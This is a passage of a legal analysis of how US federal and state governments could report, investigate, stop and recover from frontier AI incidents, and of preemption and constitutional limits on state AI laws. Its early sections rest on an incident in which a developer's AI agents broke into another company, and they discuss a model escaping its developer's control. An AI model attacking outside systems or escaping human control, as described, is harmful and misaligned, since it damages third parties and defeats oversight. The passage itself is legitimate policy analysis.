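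The FBI needs probable cause of a crime to get such a warrant. Between July 13 and July 20, the Hugging Face attack looked like ordinary hacking by an unknown person, so a judge would probably have issued a warrant. Once OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers, the government would have had to explain who had committed the crime. Congress could fix this by letting judges authorize the removal of a harmful AI agent even if no person meant it to cause harm.

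Governors may have the strongest power of any official to order a halt. Under the California Emergency Services Act, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency when there is extreme peril to people and property that local governments cannot handle alone, and the act lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause. The governor can then use the state's full police power in the affected area and take private property, with compensation. Governors relied on emergency laws to close businesses during COVID-19, and in 2021 a California appeals court upheld Governor Newsom's broad use of the act.

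On that basis, a California governor could probably order a San Francisco company to shut down a model that was endangering lives. No federal statute gives the president such a clear power over a domestic company outside wartime. Nobody has tested the governor's power on an AI developer, and the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, would not have justified using it. A shutdown order would also work only if the company knew how to comply. Newsom recently signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, which suggests the state is not sure that companies do.

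### The national cyber plan

If an attack does serious damage, the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 divides the federal response among agencies. The FBI leads the investigation of the attacker, CISA helps victims secure their systems, and the intelligence agencies supply information about the threat. A private company remains responsible for restoring its own network and can decline CISA's help. For a significant incident, one likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety, the agencies form a joint group to coordinate their work. The Hugging Face attack probably would not have counted as significant.

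The plan fits an AI incident awkwardly because it treats the attacker and the victim as different parties, but OpenAI was the source of the attack, a victim of its own agents and the holder of most of the evidence. CISA might be helping to secure a company's network while the FBI was investigating its staff. CISA published a draft update of the plan in December 2024, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 the administration told agencies to account for AI in their incident response guidance. CISA also has a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI-related incidents.

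None of these documents puts an agency in charge of a model that has escaped its developer's control. Federal plans generally address the effects of a disaster, with separate plans for biological and nuclear incidents. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, health officials could declare a public health emergency and use the biological plan regardless of how the attacker learned to grow it. This approach is sensible for treating patients and restoring power, but it does not address the model, which might help another attacker the following week.

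### The Stafford Act

The main federal disaster law, the Stafford Act of 1988, lets the president send money, supplies and personnel to states after a disaster. It has two kinds of declaration, and the difference matters for AI.

A "major disaster" means a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. A cyberattack that opened a dam would qualify because it caused a flood, but one that shut down hospital computers in ten states would not, however many patients it harmed. Whether an engineered disease would qualify is arguable. President Trump declared major disasters in every state over COVID-19 in 2020, but an AI-designed pathogen would be harder to call a natural catastrophe.

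An "emergency" is much broader. It covers any situation where the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe, so it could include a cyberattack or an AI agent outside human control. A governor normally has to ask first, but the president can act alone when the federal government has primary responsibility, as President Clinton did after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Federal help under an emergency declaration is limited to $5 million unless the president finds that more is needed and reports to Congress.

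The Stafford Act pays for things like shelters, medical care and work by state and local governments. Some nonprofits, including hospitals, can also qualify, but a company like Hugging Face could not claim the cost of rebuilding its servers. In 2021, Congress created a separate fund for technical help, which the secretary of homeland security can use after declaring a significant cyber incident. Congress provided $100 million over five years, which would pay for many specialists but cover little of the damage from a long national outage.

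The government can also respond without either declaration. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Department relaxed limits on truck drivers' hours so that more fuel could travel by road. Waivers like that are often more useful than money in the first few days.

### The National Guard and help from other states

Governors can call up the National Guard, which has cyber units in many states. In July 2025, Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, sent Guard cyber specialists to St. Paul after an attack on the city's computers overwhelmed its staff. In 2019, Louisiana's governor declared an emergency after ransomware hit several school districts, and the declaration let state experts help local officials.

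The National Guard can serve under the governor with state pay, under the governor with federal pay, or under the president. Guard members under the governor can help enforce the law if state law allows it. Once the president takes command, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars them from doing so. Governors therefore have good reason to keep command if troops may need to guard a data center or keep order during a blackout.

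States can also borrow staff and equipment under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996 and every state has joined. The governor of the affected state declares an emergency and asks for help. The state that sends help keeps paying its workers and bills the affected state afterward, and the affected state recognizes the workers' professional licenses. The compact covers emergencies of almost any cause, so nobody would have to decide whether an AI incident qualified.

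Its weakness is that a state may keep whatever it needs for its own protection, which would worsen the shortage of outside help that Franco fears. If agents attacked water systems in thirty states at once, every governor would want the same few specialists, and most would refuse to lend them. The federal government could choose where to send its own experts, but it could not order states to lend theirs.

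### Powers and gaps at each stage

| Stage | Federal power | State power | What neither can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | CISA can require reports from attacked infrastructure companies once its rule takes effect | California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois will follow | Clearly require a developer to report that its agents broke into another company without causing injury or catastrophe |
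| Investigate | FBI warrants and subpoenas, FTC demands, congressional subpoenas, and section 705 while the Defense Production Act lasts | Attorney general subpoenas that courts can enforce | Send a permanent team of accident investigators into an AI laboratory, with power to compel answers and publish what went wrong |
| Stop | A court order against the developer, or a warrant to seize accounts and remove malicious code | A court order, or possibly a governor's emergency order | Suspend a model by agency order in normal times, or recall copies of an open-weight model |
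| Recover | CISA's technical help, the cyber response fund and Stafford Act aid | Emergency powers, the National Guard and help from other states | Follow a published plan for a model that has escaped control, or guarantee enough specialists if every state needs them at once |

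## When federal law overrides state AI law

A valid federal law could displace the state frontier AI laws, but Congress has not passed one. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025 (the preemption order) directs federal agencies to act against state AI laws.

### Four kinds of preemption

Courts recognize four kinds of preemption. California's rule that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days can illustrate all of them.

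Under express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. If Congress barred states from requiring AI developers to report safety incidents, California's reporting requirement would be void. Judges would still have to decide which state laws the ban covered. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to" airline prices, routes and services, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Supreme Court held that this prevented states from using their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements.

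Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that Congress must have meant to leave the states no room. Michigan once required interstate gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. In *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down this requirement because Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate gas rates and facilities. If a federal agency licensed frontier models from training to retirement, a court might block California's reporting requirements even if the federal statute never mentioned them.

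Conflict preemption in its strict form applies only when a company cannot obey both laws. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), state law required stronger warnings on a generic drug while federal law required its label to match the brand-name version, so the state claims failed. A federal order to keep an incident secret would similarly conflict with California's reporting rule. Different federal and state reporting deadlines would not conflict, since a company can meet both by meeting the shorter one.

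The loosest kind, obstacle preemption, displaces a state law that a company can obey alongside federal law but that defeats what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints for 1987 models. The Court threw out a lawsuit claiming that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because the claim would have taken away that choice. If Congress gave AI developers 30 days to investigate incidents because it feared that hasty reports would mislead officials, a shorter state deadline might be an obstacle. Justice Clarence Thomas rejects this doctrine because he thinks it lets judges strike down state laws based on purposes that Congress never enacted.

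Judges also apply a presumption against preemption. Since *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), they have assumed that federal law does not displace the states' traditional police powers unless Congress clearly intended it to. The Supreme Court dropped the presumption in 2016 for statutes that expressly preempt state law. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), it refused to apply the presumption to state rules for oil tankers, because the federal government had regulated shipping since the country's earliest days. An opponent of SB 53 could argue that frontier AI, like oil tankers, is not a traditional subject of state regulation. But the federal government has no long history of regulating AI, and protecting residents from physical harm is among the most traditional state functions.

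### Why an executive order is not enough

A president's policy is not a law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court let Kansas prosecute restaurant workers who had used other people's Social Security numbers. The Court reasoned that federal officials' enforcement priorities could not displace a state's criminal law, even if the prosecutions upset those priorities.

A direct presidential order to the states also failed. In 2005 President George W. Bush instructed state courts to reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals, because the International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States violated their treaty rights. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with the state because Congress had never made the treaty obligation binding in American courts.

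The best precedent for a president seeking to override state law is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). The Court set aside a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with agreements that President Clinton had made with Germany and other countries. An AI agreement with China might support a similar argument, but the preemption order is not based on any international agreement.

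A federal agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress gave it. In 1982 the Court let a federal regulation on savings and loan associations override California's limits on certain mortgage terms, because Congress had given the agency broad power over those lenders. Four years later the Court held that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could not override state rules on how telephone companies depreciate equipment, because Congress had left that subject to the states.

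Charlie Bullock of LawAI notes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that the preemption order does not claim to preempt state law. It instructs the Justice Department to sue states, the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws and withhold money, the FCC to consider a federal standard, and the FTC to explain when its own statute displaces state rules. It also asks White House officials to draft legislation for Congress. Of these steps, only legislation passed by Congress could clearly settle whether federal law overrides state AI laws.

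### The Justice Department and Colorado

Section 3 of the order created the litigation task force, which Attorney General Pam Bondi announced on January 9, 2026. The order suggests suing on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override it. The task force may also use any other legal theory that the attorney general finds sound.

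The difficulty with the preemption theory is that there are hardly any federal AI regulations to displace state law. Bullock adds that a company facing high costs under a state law could make the preemption argument itself. The administration's best answer is the open-ended third category, which its main case so far has relied on.

Colorado enacted its Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 24-205, in 2024. The act required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". xAI sued in April 2026, mainly on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case on the company's side. The department argued that the act violated equal protection because it exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A stay then paused the dispute, and in May the legislature replaced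 the act before any court had decided whether it was constitutional.

The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions in fields such as employment, housing, insurance and health care. Developers must supply documentation, and businesses that use the systems must notify the people affected. According to a joint comment to the FTC by the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), the law allocates fault under Colorado's existing discrimination statutes. It limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, advertised, configured or otherwise agreed to.

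The lawsuits probably sped up the change, but they don't fully explain it. Governor Jared Polis had criticized the act ever since he signed it, and had even supported broad federal preemption to get rid of it. A state whose leaders believed in their law would have had good reason to wait for a ruling.

In August the Justice Department backed xAI in a second case, the company's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's views without making the government a party.

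A broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which the department announced on November 5, has replaced the original task force. It coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI. It took over the earlier group's open matters and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the memorandum that created it puts it in charge of civil lawsuits the department brings over AI and of advice on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation". One of its leaders plans to press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave. The same officials may therefore urge developers to keep safeguards while considering suits against states that require developers to publish theirs.

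### Commerce's list and the broadband money

The order gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to identify "onerous" state AI laws. The list is meant to guide lawsuits and determine which states lose federal money, but it has no legal force of its own.

The largest sum at stake is in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet service to places without it. In June 2025 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, withdrew approval for "non-deployment" spending, which covers things other than building networks, such as digital literacy classes and devices. That and other cuts left an estimated $21 billion or more unspent. Under Section 5(a) of the preemption order, the Commerce Department must make states with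 onerous AI laws ineligible for this non-deployment money, as far as federal law allows.

The claimed legal basis is NTIA's power to approve a state's spending plan if the plan is "in the public interest" and serves the purposes of the broadband statute. Under this argument, AI services need fast networks, so a patchwork of state AI laws would reduce the value of the networks the program pays for.

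In *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (2026), Brian McGrail, a lawyer at the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argues that the statute weighs against withholding a state's share over its AI laws. Congress fixed each share by formula, based largely on how many locations lack service, and required that money a state fails to use go to other states under the same formula. NTIA's approval power concerns how a state proposes to spend its share. If the agency could also consider any state policy that affects demand for the internet, it could deny money to states that restrict cryptocurrency. This reading is convincing. McGrail's employer has an interest in preserving AI safety laws, but the argument would hold for any unrelated policy.

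The dispute also raises the constitutional test for conditions on federal grants. *South Dakota v. Dole*, the drinking-age case, set out five requirements.

| Requirement | Applied to the broadband money |
|---|---|
| The spending must serve the general welfare | Probably met, because courts leave this judgment almost entirely to Congress |
| States must be able to tell from the law what they are agreeing to | Probably not met, because the broadband statute never mentions AI and states joined the program years before the order |
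| The condition must relate to the purpose of the program | Doubtful, because the only link is that AI services use the networks |
| The condition must not require a state to violate the Constitution | Probably met, because a state may constitutionally choose to have no AI law |
| The pressure must not amount to compulsion | Probably met, because West Virginia's estimated non-deployment money, among the highest relative to budget, is about 2.8 percent of annual spending |

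Bullock thinks states could at least argue that the condition is coercive, but McGrail's figures weaken that argument. The Medicaid money threatened in *NFIB v. Sebelius* came to more than 10 percent of a state's budget every year, while the broadband money is a one-time payment. The states have a much better argument under the clear-notice requirement. That argument depends on the statute's wording, because Congress can delegate the power to set a condition only if the law makes the delegation clear.

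The administration's best defense is procedural. Congress exempted NTIA's broadband decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law under which people challenge federal agencies. It also sent lawsuits over those decisions to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and told that court to uphold the decisions unless they involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States would reply that a decision outside the agency's authority doesn't count as a decision under the statute, but the Supreme Court has recently described that exception as narrow. Courts are more reluctant to let Congress bar constitutional claims, so the *Dole* test may matter more than McGrail expects, as the only way to get a judge to consider the merits.

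A recent case gives the states some encouragement. In 2025 the Transportation Department began requiring grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. That November a federal judge in Rhode Island held the condition unlawful because the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on spending conditions. Under the special review rules for broadband money, states cannot argue that a condition is arbitrary, and they may not be able to argue that it exceeds statutory authority.

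Section 5(b) extends the idea to other grants. More than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government gives state and local governments is discretionary, meaning that agencies have some choice over who gets it. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) reports that the draft of the order leaked in November 2025 described a possible bargain. A state without a disfavored AI law would agree not to enact one, and a state that already had one would agree not to enforce it in any year it received the grant. Whether an agency can do this depends on the wording of each grant program. If agencies attached such conditions to emergency preparedness grants, a state could lose money for handling the disasters that its AI law was meant to prevent.

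The threat to withhold broadband money can work even if the states would win in court, because a case might delay the money for years. Small rural states need the money most. California, New York and Illinois can better afford to lose it, so the threat is more likely to discourage other states from passing frontier AI laws than to undo the laws in those three.

### The FCC and a federal disclosure standard

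Section 6 is closest in subject to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It directs the FCC, which regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies, to begin a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC must start within 90 days after Commerce publishes its list.

The order does not name a statute that would let the FCC do this. The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, said in 2025 that the agency was looking at whether the Communications Act of 1934 gives it authority over AI. That act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, which carry a customer's messages unchanged from one point to another, whereas a chatbot composes answers. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, thinks the FCC is highly unlikely to succeed.

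The FCC might instead call AI an "information service", a category that Congress has left largely unregulated, and argue that states cannot regulate it either. It tried something similar with broadband in 2017, when it gave up most of its authority over internet providers and barred states from regulating them. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the blanket ban, reasoning that an agency cannot preempt state laws on a subject it has no power to regulate. California's internet rules later took effect.

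The FCC could still usefully draft a standard and recommend that Congress enact it, which Bullock suggests the order may have meant. The standard would not preempt state law until Congress enacted it.

### The FTC's policy statement

The FTC had the same March deadline as Commerce but did not propose its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until July 1. Both of its commissioners voted for the proposal, which was open for public comment until July 31. The FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

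The legal basis is the ban on deceptive practices in section 5 of the FTC Act. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the theory step by step:

1. AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's purpose.
2. A company that secretly trains its system toward some other goal, such as an ideological one, therefore deceives those customers.
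3. Obeying a state law is no excuse for deception.
4. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with section 5, and federal law displaces it.

The first three steps are plausible in some cases. The fourth is harder to establish because the FTC would have to find a state law that requires deception. The FTC announcement uses Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as its example, which the state had already repealed, as Robbie Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The proposed statement also criticizes the replacement law, on the ground that developers might distort their models' answers to avoid liability for discrimination by their customers.

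Neither version of Colorado's law requires a model to produce false statements. Bullock points out that the old act covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. Under the FTC's own theory, a company can avoid deception by telling customers clearly and repeatedly what its system is designed to do. A company that did this could comply with both Colorado law and section 5, so the two do not strictly conflict.

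The FTC's best reply is therefore obstacle preemption. As Arnold & Porter describes it, the commission could argue that laws like Colorado's make undisclosed distortion more likely, because they push developers to alter answers in ways that are hard to disclose fully. But section 5 has coexisted with state consumer protection laws for generations, and Bullock knows of no case in which the FTC has used section 5 to preempt a state consumer protection or civil rights law. The only decision the commission cites on preemption is *Schneidewind*, which depended on a detailed federal scheme for gas pipelines that has no counterpart here.

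The document's form is a further problem, because a policy statement tells the public how an agency reads the law but creates no legal duties. In 2005 the FCC adopted a policy statement on open access to the internet, and three years later it tried to enforce those principles against Comcast for interfering with file sharing. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation note that a federal appeals court vacated the order in 2010 because policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". Similarly, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court did not defer to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration, in the introduction to a regulation, that its approval of drug labels preempted lawsuits over inadequate warnings. The Court upheld the verdict that a musician who had lost her arm had won against the drug's maker.

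The proposed statement could still influence companies, since an FTC investigation is expensive even if the commission would lose in court. But it has little bearing on frontier safety. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its safeguards, which makes customers less likely to be deceived by them. A model that openly refuses to answer questions about nerve agents doesn't mislead anyone. The theory might apply to a developer that made its model quietly give useless answers to those questions while advertising complete accuracy, but no state frontier law requires developers to do that.

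### What this means for the frontier AI laws

The administration's leaked draft order criticized SB 53 by name, alongside Colorado's act, and dismissed concern about catastrophic risk as "purely speculative suspicion". The signed order dropped both passages. Bullock concluded that federal action against SB 53 had gone from virtually certain to probable.

That action has yet to reach the courts. The Colorado case concerns discrimination and the Minnesota case sexual images, and no suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 appears to have been filed by early December 2026. This is partly because New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Companies also have little reason to sue, since the large developers were already publishing safety frameworks before the law required it, and OpenAI now wants California's reporting rule to be stronger.

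However, nothing in the order protects these laws. Its only exemptions are in section 8, which covers the legislation that White House officials were to draft. That draft was not to preempt state laws on child safety, most aspects of AI data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The exemptions do not mention catastrophic risk, and they do not restrict the lawsuits or the withholding of grants, so even a state's child safety law could in principle be a target.

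## How far one state's law can reach

A state AI law can be unconstitutional even if Congress never passes a statute to displace it. The Constitution limits how much a state may interfere with interstate trade, who can be sued in its courts, and how far it may involve itself in foreign affairs. These limits matter most for New York and Illinois, because most companies covered by their frontier AI laws are headquartered elsewhere.

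### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate commerce, and courts have long held that it also places an unwritten limit on state laws. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies even when Congress has not used its power. Congress can lift the limit, as it did in 1945 when it authorized states to regulate insurance.

The core of the doctrine is a ban on protectionism, which means a state may not burden out-of-state businesses in order to favor its own. Bullock writes that a state would probably be acting unconstitutionally if it placed burdensome duties on developers elsewhere and exempted those at home. The three frontier AI laws do not discriminate in this way, since their thresholds depend on computing power and revenue. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* likewise finds no discrimination in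 the significant state AI laws it considers.

A state law that treats everyone alike and affects interstate commerce only incidentally is still invalid if its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), when it struck down an Arizona order requiring a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state. The company already used a packing shed 31 miles away in California, and a new one in Arizona would have cost about $200,000. Bullock notes that Arizona was only trying to help its growers, and that the Court distinguished the case from those about safety laws, where it had long accepted local rules.

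The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. They argued that the Constitution almost automatically forbids a state law that in practice controls commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in the Court's opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) that many, maybe most, state laws influence what people do in other states.

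Six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* balancing test in some form, and five thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The farmers still lost 5 to 4 because one of those five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral and health concerns. A company that challenged a frontier AI law would face the same difficulty, since a judge would have to compare compliance costs with the value of avoiding a disaster that may never happen.

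*Ross* left some protection against laws that directly regulate conduct in other states. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes a footnote from the opinion about *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), in which four justices refused to enforce an Illinois securities law because it regulated transactions wholly outside Illinois that involved people with no connection to the state. The footnote suggests that such a law may exceed a state's territorial authority for reasons other than the Commerce Clause. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo from a startup lobbying group, relies on this reasoning but concedes that practical effects in other states do not by themselves invalidate a law.

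Lower courts have struck down all or part of some state laws for controlling sales in other states. In 2015 the federal appeals court that covers California refused to let the state collect royalties for artists on art sales in other states, even when the seller lived in California, but it left the rest of the statute in place. In 2025 another appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales outside the state. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) cites the Minnesota ruling and makes the fullest case against state AI laws. Perault and Ramaswamy both work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups.

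### A model that stays in Texas

Suppose a company has its headquarters, staff and data centers in Austin and earns $2 billion a year. It sells an older model to customers in California. In Texas, it has also trained a stronger model that only its staff use. The company would probably first argue that California's SB 53 does not cover the stronger model. California courts presume that state laws apply only within the state unless the legislature intended otherwise, and SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention location. If that argument failed, the company's constitutional case would depend on which SB 53 duty California was trying to enforce.

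| Duty under a California-style law | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on the model sold in California | Safe | The duty attaches to a sale in the state |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it for that model | Safe | Same |
| Make no misleading statements about the risks | Safe for statements to Californians | States have always protected residents from deception |
| Report an incident in which the internal model harms someone in California | Probably safe | The harm occurs in the state |
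| Report an incident that never leaves the company's Texas computers | Vulnerable | Nothing has happened in California |
| Summarize the risks of using the internal model | Vulnerable | The company trains, tests and uses the model in Texas |
| Protect whistleblowers who work in Austin | Vulnerable | Texas has the main interest in Texas jobs |

The company's best argument is that *Ross* let California set conditions only for the pork that farmers sold there. California could not have demanded reports on pigs whose meat went to Ohio. By the same reasoning, selling one model in California should not let the state supervise everything else the company does. Perault and Ramaswamy make a similar point about New York's original RAISE Act, which they say would make an Austin company publish information about safety practices chosen and carried out outside New York.

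California would answer that, unlike pigs in Ohio, an AI agent that escapes from a server in Austin could enter a hospital's network in Fresno within minutes. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), the Supreme Court let Michigan prosecute a man for a fraud he directed from Illinois, because he meant it to cause harm in Michigan and it did. The company also does business in California, unlike the people in *Edgar v. MITE*. The burden on the company is light, because it has to summarize only the assessments it makes.

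California's answer is convincing once an agent has reached other people's computers. It is weaker for routine summaries, because a risk that has not materialized is not yet an effect in California, and the company did not intend any harm. The company would have a slightly better than even chance of defeating the duty to provide those summaries. A legislature could improve the state's odds by limiting the duty to internal models that can reach the internet.

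A victory for the Texas company would do little for OpenAI or Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco. California can require a company to report on a model that its staff use in California, even if the servers are in another state. The ruling would limit New York and Illinois more, because they have less connection to the work inside most laboratories.

The *Pike* argument is strongest for open-weight models. In *Ross*, a farmer could change all his pens, separate the pork meant for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy note that a developer who posts weights online has no practical way to keep them out of a state, even if the license forbids their use there. But a large company can publish a safety framework cheaply, and smaller companies do not need one. Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt that the state laws make anyone much safer, but Bullock rightly treats that as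 a policy question for legislators.

Online businesses once had a stronger claim that a state's law reached too far. In 1997 a federal judge struck down a New York law on sexual material online, partly because website owners could not tell where their readers were. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that this premise is out of date. It cites the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding a Texas age-check law for pornography sites, and notes that companies can now adjust their services state by state. The law firm Ropes & Gray suggests that AI models may be even easier to restrict by location than web pages. That is true of a chatbot on the developer's own servers, but the developer cannot train a model one way for Illinois and another for Indiana without paying for training twice.

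No court appears to have ruled on these arguments in a case about a frontier AI law. xAI's suit against Colorado included a Commerce Clause claim, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, but the legislature replaced the act before any ruling. According to PPC Land, xAI's earlier case against California's law on disclosing training data raised other constitutional objections, and a judge refused to block that law in March 2026.

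### Whom a state can bring to court

A state's courts also need power over the defendant, called personal jurisdiction. Under the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, a company can face any kind of lawsuit in a state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Elsewhere, the claim generally has to relate to the company's own dealings with the state. In 2021 the Supreme Court let crash victims sue Ford in Montana and Minnesota over cars it had first sold in other states, because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models there. An AI company with customers throughout the country would find it hard to contest jurisdiction in a similar suit.

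A state with jurisdiction over a company cannot govern everything the company does. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, the Supreme Court said that a state may not punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it occurred. Florida's request for an order restricting OpenAI's development of new models could test that limit, because OpenAI does much of that work in California.

### Foreign affairs and classified information

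The federal government controls foreign policy, and courts can strike down a state law that intrudes on it. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that Oregon could not withhold an inheritance from East German heirs based on its judges' assessment of how East Germany treated property. In 2000 the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business with Burma, because Congress had chosen a different set of sanctions. A federal judge blocked Montana's ban on TikTok in 2023, partly because the state was trying to make policy toward China.

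The frontier AI laws avoid this problem by applying the same rules to American and foreign developers. A state ban on all Chinese models would be much easier to challenge in court. In early 2025, Texas and New York took the more modest step of barring DeepSeek's app from government devices. A state has more freedom over what its own employees may use, though the Massachusetts case shows that even its purchasing rules can conflict with a federal statute.

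States also lack secure access to federal intelligence. The benchmark under the June 2026 security order is classified, so a California official who receives a developer's risk summary may not know that the NSA has tested the same model and found it dangerous. Company staff who have seen the classified assessment could commit a crime by describing it to an official who lacks a clearance.

Some state officials hold security clearances. A 2010 executive order lets federal agencies sponsor them, usually up to the "secret" level, and lets governors see classified information without a background check. But the federal government decides what to share, and state law cannot compel it to share more. A governor who learned from a secret briefing that a model was dangerous would also struggle to defend a shutdown order in open court. State officials therefore need the developer's unclassified test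 results, even when federal testers know more.

### Foreign developers and models that anyone can download

A foreign company that runs an online service for Californians can probably be sued in California. In 2025 the federal appeals court covering the state let a California shopper sue Shopify, a Canadian company, for allegedly tracking him through his phone. A company that only posts a model's weights for the whole world has a better defense. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an injured worker could not sue a British manufacturer in New Jersey, because it had sold its machines to the United States generally without targeting that state. Congress could reach such a company more easily. In 2025 the Court upheld a federal statute that makes certain Palestinian organizations answer in American courts for attacks abroad, and held that the Fifth Amendment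 does not limit federal power in the same way that the Fourteenth limits the states.

Winning a case against a foreign developer might achieve little. Courts in one country generally do not collect another government's penalties, so California would need to find the company's money in the United States. It could instead regulate a cloud provider or software company that offers the foreign model to Californians. If a person runs a downloaded copy on his own computer, there is no such company to regulate. The developer's duties to publish and report would not stop him, and only laws against what he does with the model would apply to him.

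### How large states set national practice

State law can also have influence beyond its legal reach. A developer normally trains a model once, runs its main safety tests once, and publishes one framework on its website. It has little reason to prepare a weaker version for states without a frontier law, so people in Ohio can read the same documents that California requires. Illinois, with fewer than 13 million people, could go further and in effect give the whole country an audit requirement, because the framework its audits check normally covers the whole company.

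The clearest evidence from 2026 is of legislators copying other states' laws. *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls New York's amendment of its RAISE Act a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", and Illinois then built on the same template. Copying also helps companies, and Bommasani and colleagues had urged states to harmonize their rules to reduce the burden on developers.

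It is harder to show that state laws have changed what developers do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviews legislation through June 2026, found that modest bills mirroring industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. The large developers already published safety frameworks, so the states have mostly made an existing practice mandatory. This still matters because companies can no longer quietly abandon it. After the Midas Project's accusation in February, OpenAI had to defend a national release under a California statute.

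One state's rules about testing and disclosure can spread beyond its borders, but a ban on releasing a model probably would not, because the developer could block users in that state and sell everywhere else. Pornhub blocked users in Texas in 2024 after the state required age checks.

The influence of large states poses a democratic problem, because Texans affected by California's laws cannot vote for its legislators. In *Ross*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried that California's market is so valuable that its rules shape businesses throughout the country. Gorsuch replied that if market size counted against a law, voters in large states would have less power over sales at home than voters in small ones. He told producers who wanted a single national rule to ask Congress for it.

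## Constitutional limits on licensing, disclosure and inspection

A federal statute would end most disputes about how far one state's law can reach, but it would have to respect the same individual rights as state laws. The First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments limit Congress directly, and courts apply their protections to the states through the Fourteenth. Developers could invoke these protections against laws that require a license before release, make them publish safety information, or let officials inspect their premises and records.

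### Is a model speech?

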